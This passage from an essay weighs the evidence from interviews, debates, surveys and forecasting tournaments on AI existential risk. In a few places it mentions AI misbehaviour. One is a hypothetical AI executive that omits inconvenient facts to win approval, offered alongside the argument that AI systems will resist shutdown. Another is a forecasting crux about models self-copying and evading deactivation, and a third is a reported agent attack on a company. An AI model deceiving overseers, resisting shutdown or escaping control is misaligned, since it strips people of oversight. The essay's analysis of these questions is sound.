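Gates then presented two arguments. The first, the alignment argument, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, instrumental convergence, was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates illustrated the second with an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and leaves inconvenient facts out of its memos to get it. At some point, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the alignment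 argument called it valid, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the instrumental convergence argument called that one valid. At least 18 people called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another.

Some researchers objected that engineers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of development, or catch them in testing before release. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, that perfect alignment isn't necessary, or that nobody would give a system such a badly designed objective. The most common objections to the argument about incentives were that designers would choose a safer objective and that people or other AIs would supervise the system. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI. This is the pattern Trammell described, in which sceptics reject the argument at different steps, so no single rebuttal would win them all over.

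The interviews also show how researchers respond to the argument when they have not sought it out. About 40 of the 97 interviewees had already heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who called the alignment argument valid, 30 had never heard of it. Roughly half of the newcomers therefore accepted the argument, compared with a little over 60% of the others. This suggests that the argument can persuade people who were not already drawn to the subject, but that hearing it is not enough to convince every competent researcher.

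However, they were accepting only one step of the argument, and someone can agree that AI systems will misread their instructions dangerously without expecting extinction. The analysts also counted anyone who ever said "valid", even if they later took it back. The analysts knew whose answers they were sorting, and nobody checked all of their decisions.

### What changed afterwards

Near the end of some calls, Gates asked whether the researcher had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 who answered, 24 (41%) said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 researchers had, the share would be 25%.

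In late July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied, a far higher response rate than in any of the surveys of AI researchers. Of those who replied, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had caused them to do something new at work.

The 42 people who reported a lasting effect were not asked which way their beliefs had moved, so they may include some who left more certain that the argument was wrong. About 60% of those who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. So did seven of the 19 people who had said during the call that they had not changed their minds. These seven may have thought about the conversation afterwards and been persuaded, or may just have found it memorable.

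Actions are harder to claim out of politeness, but the researchers who reported them were not the ones who had expressed interest. During the calls, 13 researchers said they might be interested in working on long-term safety, usually if they could learn more or find a specific problem to work on. None of the 13 later reported doing anything new at work. The 12 researchers who did report something new had either told Gates they would not work on long-term safety or had not answered the question.

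If the interviews were repeated now, fewer researchers would be hearing the arguments for the first time. Gates's example of surprising progress was GPT-3, which could write some text and a little code, and many of the interviewees' expectations about timing date from that period. Their objections are less dated. A sceptic in 2026 can still say that testing and supervision will be good enough, but would have more incidents to explain.

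### What researchers liked to read

Gates and Collin Burns, another researcher, then tried written material. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates 2022) describes a pilot study in which randomly chosen authors from three machine-learning conferences read introductory texts on AI safety. Each text had 28 to 30 readers, who rated how much they liked it and agreed with it. They preferred technical writing aimed at machine-learning researchers, and usually written by them, over philosophical writing.

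One commenter on Gates's post noticed that the unpopular texts included essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. It is unclear whether readers disliked the philosophical style or the conclusion. Carlsmith's report also takes more than an hour to read, so some of its low ratings may have come from people who had not finished it. The commenter worried that gentler introductions might recruit people to work on problems with less bearing on existential risk. A reader might agree with an essay on how larger models develop unexpected abilities and still think talk of extinction is silly.

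Readers who trust authors from their own field are relying on credentials, which makes more sense for claims about how models behave than for the claim that a future system would seize power.

### The Munk Debate

Gates's interviewees heard one person's account of the arguments, while the audience at a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 heard both sides. The Munk Debates poll their audience before and after each event. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies complex systems, argued against it.

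Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of three percentage points to LeCun and Mitchell. This made them the winners, although about 64% of the audience still agreed with the motion. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* put the swing at four points, and one early report put it at six.

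Even the official figure may not reflect any change of opinion. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Suppose that 1,000 people had voted beforehand, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and that nobody changed their mind. If 50% of the supporters and 57% of the opponents then answered the email, the final vote would be 335 to 188, or 64% in favour. A slightly higher response rate from the side that thought it had done well could produce the whole swing.

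Many people could also have changed sides even though the overall swing was small. The three-point fall was the net change in support, although a news item on the site of Munk Debates (2023) says that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. If 200 of those 1,000 voters had stopped supporting the motion and 170 had started, 37% of the audience would have changed sides, but support would still have fallen by only three points. To count everyone who switched, the organisers would have had to match each person's two votes.

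Debaters can also win audience votes by performing well. The largest swing in the series before the AI debate was 28 points, in 2013, for the motion that men are obsolete. Few of the people who changed their votes can have seriously believed it.

Viewers who discussed the AI debate online disagreed about which side had argued better. One thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved slightly towards Bengio, having heard nothing new from LeCun and Mitchell. How much an argument changes someone's mind depends on both its quality and what they have already heard.

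### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched each person's answers from before and after a Harvard event. At the event, on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience did so for another 13. Kestin's counterarguments included the suggestion that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

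About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median could have risen 20 points even if the middle respondent's estimate changed only slightly, for example from 58% to 62%, because that change crosses from one range to the next.

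Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same range twice. Of the other 35, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The table shows how this varied with what people said they knew before the talk. It leaves out the only person who had heard nothing about the subject, who moved up.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Moved up | Same range | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
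| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The trend across the whole table is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experts' fall could easily be. Only two experts changed their answers, and if each was equally likely to go up or down, both would go down a quarter of the time. None of the ten experts moved up, which is more striking, but this would still happen about 8% of the time if experts were as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of Kestin's counterarguments, which is possible, but nobody asked the two experts why they had moved.

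Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave similar estimates to those who had barely heard of them, whereas in Field's survey familiarity was weakly associated with greater concern. By the end of the evening, the least familiar were the most worried. Both patterns apply only to people who would attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sceptics who already knew the arguments and newcomers who found the title absurd had little reason to go.

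The audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When students surveyed Harvard undergraduates in 2024 with the same sentence, about 40% agreed. The undergraduates answered two years earlier, but the difference is too large for the date alone to explain. A talk that moves people already at 50% might have no effect on people at 2%, or might only irritate them.

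Soares is also an author of the study. He is president of MIRI and co-wrote the book that the event was promoting, and his co-author on the study moderated the event. They published the full wording of the questions and a long list of the study's weaknesses, and their interests probably did not distort the counts, which are simple. Their interpretation deserves more suspicion. Confidence rose along with the estimates, which they take as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs, but people who fall for a misleading talk also become more confident.

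Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them moved up, the share of people who moved up falls from 33% to 22%. Those who answered both surveys got the second one on their phones just after an hour of argument for one conclusion, and some may have given the answer that seemed to be expected. Surveying a second audience before and after a talk on another subject would have helped to show how much of the shift came from the setting. Gates asked again months later, but nobody did so here.

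The broad ranges make individual changes hard to interpret. A shift from 41% to 59% counts as no change, while a shift from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point change.

A less obvious problem is that people rated their earlier exposure only after the event. Two people might have read the same three articles beforehand. One finds the talk full of surprises, raises her estimate and concludes that she had known little. The other recognises most of it, keeps his estimate and says that he had known a great deal. The table would then show less exposed people moving more, even though these two had been equally exposed. Kestin and Soares could have avoided this by asking about exposure in the first survey.

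### Why newcomers move more

People who judge evidence equally well will still move by different amounts if they start with different amounts of it. So even if the table is accurate and newcomers do move more, it doesn't follow that experts have spotted a flaw in the argument or have closed minds.

One simple way to model this is to treat a person's estimate as a running tally of considerations for and against the danger. Statisticians write such a belief as Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the weight of the considerations for and *b* the weight of those against. The person's estimate is

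*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

A newcomer with a little evidence on each side might start at Beta(2, 2), and an expert with ten times as much at Beta(20, 20). Both would say 50%. They then hear a talk with four good reasons to believe in the danger, and each adds four to *a*. The last row of the table shows the result if all four had pointed the other way.

| | Newcomer | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the talk | Beta(2, 2): 50% | Beta(20, 20): 50% |
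| After four considerations for the danger | Beta(6, 2): 75% | Beta(24, 20): 55% |
| After four considerations against it | Beta(2, 6): 25% | Beta(20, 24): 45% |

The newcomer moves by 25 points and the expert by about 5, although they heard the same talk and made the same calculation. The newcomer also becomes more certain. The standard deviation of the belief, which measures uncertainty, falls from 22 points to 14 for the newcomer and from 8 to 7 for the expert. This fits the Harvard results, where people who had heard only a little about the subject gained 0.8 points of confidence on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

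The last row matters most to an outsider. The model predicts that newcomers would have moved just as far in the opposite direction if LeCun had given the talk, so which way they move depends on who was invited to speak.

Real experts may move even less than the model suggests, because they have often heard the four considerations before and should not count them again. That would explain why three-quarters of the Harvard attendees who had heard a great deal about the arguments did not change their answers, and why the viewer who heard LeCun and Mitchell make familiar points moved towards Bengio.

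An expert's steadiness is reasonable only if the 40 considerations in the tally are independent. Someone who counts one essay's point 20 times because 20 colleagues repeated it will be as hard to persuade as someone with 20 independent reasons, and will feel just as well informed. This can happen to a safety researcher at MIRI or to a professor whose whole department thinks the subject is ridiculous.

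### Persuasion as evidence

The likelihood ratio used earlier for experts who agree also applies to people who change their minds. Suppose a good speaker wins over 60% of newcomers with a sound argument and 50% with an unsound one. Nine of the 15 Harvard attendees who had heard only a little moved up. An outsider who had thought the argument equally likely to be sound or unsound should then be about 57% confident that it is sound. Even this small gain depends on the 15 people having judged independently, but they had all listened to the same speaker in the same room. The 60% and 50% are invented, and the true rates could be closer together or even reversed, since an unsound argument can be simpler and more exciting than a sound one.

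Researchers could get more useful results by randomly assigning people to hear Soares, LeCun or both, and comparing each person's answers before the event, just after it and six months later. If people who had heard both sides at their best kept changing their views in the same direction, an outsider would have some reason to follow them. The Munk Debate has come closest to this so far, and the overall balance of opinion in its audience hardly changed. Forecasters have argued with each other for much longer in structured debates, and their records of accuracy on other questions can be compared.

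Persuasion is much better evidence about why people disagree. If sceptical researchers had simply never heard the argument, most should have accepted it when Gates explained it. About half of those new to alignment accepted the step they heard, so ignorance probably accounts for some of the scepticism Gates found in 2022. The rest heard the same explanation, could ask questions and still thought the argument was wrong.

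## Forecasting tournaments: judging expertise by accuracy

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise an outsider can get, but they require questions whose answers can eventually be checked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasts on such questions for about twenty years, mostly in politics and economics. In his government-funded tournaments, members of the public matched or beat experts in some subjects, and the most accurate became known as superforecasters. An outsider who can't choose between a machine-learning professor and a safety researcher could ask a superforecaster instead, or score the forecasts of all three and listen to whoever is most accurate.

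A common marking scheme is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If it rains, someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters cannot expect to do better by stating a probability they don't believe, so the score discourages both bluster and false modesty. But it needs outcomes, and nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today.

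### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant subjects. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) describes the plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and arrive at estimates both groups could accept.

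Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and after that in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the institute paid prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

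In 2022 the institute could not reward people for being right about 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers. The idea is that careful people who work hard on a question get closer to the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth yourself.

The table shows the median forecasts for AI from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

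| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Extinction here meant a world population below 5,000. An AI that took permanent control but left a billion people alive would not count, although it would under the general question in AI Impacts' surveys. The experts' 3% therefore does not contradict the 5% median from those surveys. The low threshold also gave the sceptics one of their better arguments, which was that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them all down.

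The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity, both gave the largest share to AI. A person can think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and still think too few people are working on the risk.

Participants with the best reciprocal scores tended to be less worried. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This is only limited evidence that the most skilful forecasters might be the least concerned, because the expert figure comes from five people and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say, and they belong to a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts.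 Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who knows what colleagues think gets high marks, whether or not the colleagues are right, so the method can reward the people Goldman called reflectors.

### What four months of argument changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side significantly changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), this was true even of the most active participants.

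Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were no longer fresh. Each team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous users exchanging hastily written notes. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements, and had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind on such a complicated subject.

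The people who stayed to the end were also an unusual sample. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9%. One commenter suspected that experts who volunteer to spend months arguing about existential risk are unusually open to strange ideas. The median of 3% therefore comes from about 30 people who finished, and AI experts in general may well think differently.

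The way FRI asked for probabilities may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey of the public, estimates given as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", were about a million times lower than estimates given as percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold drop would lower the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3%.

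### The adversarial collaboration

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants were chosen for their opposing views, so their estimates don't show what forecasters in general think. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

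Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with FRI's research director. Karger gives the groups' starting points as about 25% and 0.1%. If those figures are exact, the concerned group came down by five points and the sceptics rose by a fiftieth of a point, which still left the two estimates more than 160 times apart. (He also quotes 6% and 1% as the tournament's figures for extinction from AI, but those are its totals for all causes.)

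The researchers had four possible explanations for the disagreement:

- The groups had not understood each other's arguments.
- They had different expectations about the next few years.
- They had different expectations about the more distant future.
- They had different views of the world that went well beyond AI.

Karger thinks that by the end participants largely understood the other side, and he sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. This is the best evidence so far against the view that scepticism about AI risk comes from ignorance of the arguments, since few critics will ever study the subject for 50 hours. However, it relies on the organisers' own judgement of how well participants understood one another, and no participant had to pass a test of that understanding.

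Karger most regretted finding so little evidence that the groups expected different things in the near term. If they had, events could have settled the dispute. Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Learning the answer to the best one would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates by only about one percentage point.

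One crux was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Both groups agreed that this would be alarming. The sceptics said it would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening. If *x* is their estimate should it not happen, then

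0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × *x*),

which makes *x* about 0.09%. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question, because the likely answer would barely change their minds. The attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to this crux but doesn't settle it. Breaking into a company is not the same as surviving independently of one.

The two groups were much closer in their long-range forecasts than in their headline figures. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Those outcomes included extinction, but also the death of half of humanity along with a large fall in wellbeing.

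Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took this to mean that the sceptics don't trust humanity to handle AI safely but expect the danger to come later. That is mostly right, but it makes their position more puzzling. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over 1,000 years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, over twenty times the sceptics' 0.12%. The longer forecast covers more kinds of disaster, which explains some of the difference. To explain the rest, the sceptics must think that very capable AI will probably arrive this century and that the most dangerous period will come well after it. They could defend this by arguing that people will hand over power to AI slowly, but some might have said 30% simply because they couldn't imagine the world over 1,000 years.

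Results from the original tournament also suggested that timing accounts for part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.225%, and AI experts gave 2%, about nine times as much. When FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the figures rose to 1% and 6%. When FRI also extended the deadline to 2200, they were 3% and 7%, so the experts' estimate was a little over twice the superforecasters'. The conditional questions were worded more loosely, and some people may have included extinction from other causes.

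Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is. In the tournament, people who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Someone's p(doom) may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect disaster, which knowledge of machine learning would do little to change.

### Scoring the short-range questions

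The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the forecasts that came due first, on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

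| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results have much the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. If they amount to one surprise, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by only two, three or four to one. An outsider who multiplied the four ratios would get about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes each row is independent evidence.

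The experts' advantage disappeared when FRI included the other subjects. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical accuracy, and the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The experts were further off on green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect rapid progress in whatever they study, which would explain why they did better on AI, where progress was rapid.

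Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules tend to be accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

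The most important result for an outsider is that participants' short-range accuracy scores had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each of the various existential risks by 2100. Scoring has so far not shown whether the worried people or the sceptics were better forecasters, though in late 2022 it was reasonable to hope that it would within a few years.

This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the scores combine forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Someone who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen would look average. One commenter on the tournament noted that some forecasters who had done especially well in a 2023 contest, including the group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster, but admitted that these were a handful of examples from an overlapping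 community.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and they said they would be more worried if general intelligence arrived early, so their estimates of the risk should still rise somewhat. But correcting their timelines would not be enough to bring the two sides into agreement. Their conditional forecast suggests that even if they were certain general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the risk by 2100 would be about 1%, compared with the concerned group's 20%.

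The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about once a month. The panel began in June 2025 and will run until 2028. At launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute looked for experts who were prominent in their fields, such as highly cited scientists, well-known economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. These ordinary credentials do not show that someone can forecast or knows the arguments about extinction. The panel's advantage is that its members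 will build up a public forecasting record on AI questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

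People can easily drop the condition when they repeat the date. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives about 40%, so the typical expert did not quite say that such a system would probably exist by then. The superforecasters' slightly earlier date is a change from 2022, when they were the more sceptical group about AI progress, although the people and the question were different.

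Panellists who had answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their expectations of how much AI will affect society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. Their forecasts may still be too cautious. FRI asked for the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

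FRI's published highlights from that round do not include an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. About 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But people can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of disaster, as AI Impacts found with its own respondents. An FRI researcher said in an online discussion that LEAP would include some questions about risk, but that the institute usually studies risk in separate projects, where it can recruit people who know the subject well.

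In the same discussion, a reader pointed out a serious mistake in how FRI had reported one of LEAP's first results. FRI had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. But FRI had asked the experts what percentage of panellists would say in December 2030 that this scenario best matched reality.

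Suppose an expert is almost certain that in 2030, 30% of the panel will choose slow progress, 47% moderate and 23% rapid. That expert would answer 23% for rapid progress, while seeing almost no chance that most of the panel would choose it. Another expert could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose rapid progress and a 77% chance that nobody would. Readers can't tell from the answer alone which of these an expert believes. FRI accepted the criticism and corrected the wording in November 2025.

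Asking people to predict a panel's verdict is useful because somebody has to decide whether a vague scenario has come true. But it makes the answers depend on what panellists think of one another as well as what they think of AI. The 2026 question about general intelligence also relies on a future vote, but FRI asked for the probability of a majority, so the 80% is a real probability.

### Do the forecasters know anything?

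Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that no forecasting tournament can produce a useful probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that extending the record of deaths caused by AI into the future would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe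 present systems rather than the ones people fear.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how impacts become rarer as size increases. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament's written arguments and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to run its computers faster and accidentally kills everyone. They conclude that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". They also point out that the AI experts' estimates varied widely. A quarter of the experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a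 quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The second group was less worried than the median superforecaster, so the dispute isn't simply between experts and superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that they never go below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but would hardly ever lose points for it. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would win on the Brier score.

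That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, about 100,000 questions would be enough on the same assumptions. That is hundreds of times more than FRI asked, so the conclusion still holds.

Their argument that forecasters have good reason to exaggerate is less convincing. Another common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will sensibly choose the high end of the plausible range. But an honest best estimate often lies near the high end anyway. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1% should say about 0.5%, the average of the two. Their suspicion that people worried about extinction are drawn to forecasting fits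 the tournament's superforecasters poorly, since few had been to an effective altruist meeting and most gave very low estimates.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) reprints the essay with a new preface. Narayanan and Kapoor published it in September, the month Coxon's post about his resignation reached 156 million views, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify to those burdened by the restrictions. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

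Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later joined Metaculus, replied to the original essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that policymakers rely on beliefs about the risk whether or not they write them down. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use words such as "negligible", which could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. Putting a number on a belief also lets people track how it changes. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Metaculus community's forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

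The example supports short-term forecasting from direct evidence, since satellites could photograph the tanks and everyone learned the answer within three months. It offers little support for a forecast about 2100. Hickman also says that people who are consistently surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they call AI hype. That is reasonable for claims about progress, but FRI's scoring suggests that how well people predict progress won't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

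She is more persuasive on how numerical estimates can reveal inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide, and one of her own examples shows this by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000.

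Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown a special ability to estimate this risk. But their argument undermines a forecast of 0.38% as much as one of 20%, so it gives an outsider no reason to settle on a low number. The forecasts are still useful for other purposes, such as finding out that two groups who seem to disagree about AI mostly disagree about when it becomes dangerous.

### Asking the machines

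In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about existential risk from AI. Each model was asked five times at each of its reasoning settings in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

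This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because developers trained the models on much of the same writing, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk says the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If *n* sources are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

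*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models are worth about ten sources. With 0.5, they are worth two. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because nobody knows the true risk, but it would be surprising if it were low.

Some of the variation is harder to explain as copying. Models that cost more to use, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates: the typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. More capable models may reason better about the danger, or they may have absorbed more of what worried people write. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' estimates, but no higher.

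AI models can also build a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives two reasons for doubt. Professional forecasters still led individual models on another leaderboard, and some of the studies that claim parity tested models on events that had already happened. Even if the models have caught up, their short-range accuracy, like that of superforecasters, has not shown whether their estimates of extinction risk are any good.

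Kauk suggests checking whether models give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If those models still gave estimates near 10%, it would be harder to attribute their agreement to copying the polls, although they would still have learned about AI from the same human arguments.

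## How mainstream attention changes who has an opinion

Forecasting records have not shown whose estimate of AI existential risk to trust, so an outsider might instead watch which way opinion is moving. Rising worry among people who follow the subject could be a sign that they have learned something. It could also be a *composition effect*, in which a group's average changes because people join or leave, without anyone changing their mind.

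Suppose 200 people studied the question early, and their estimates of the risk average 25%. The subject then reaches the front pages, and 1,800 newcomers form opinions that average 8%. The average for all 2,000 people is

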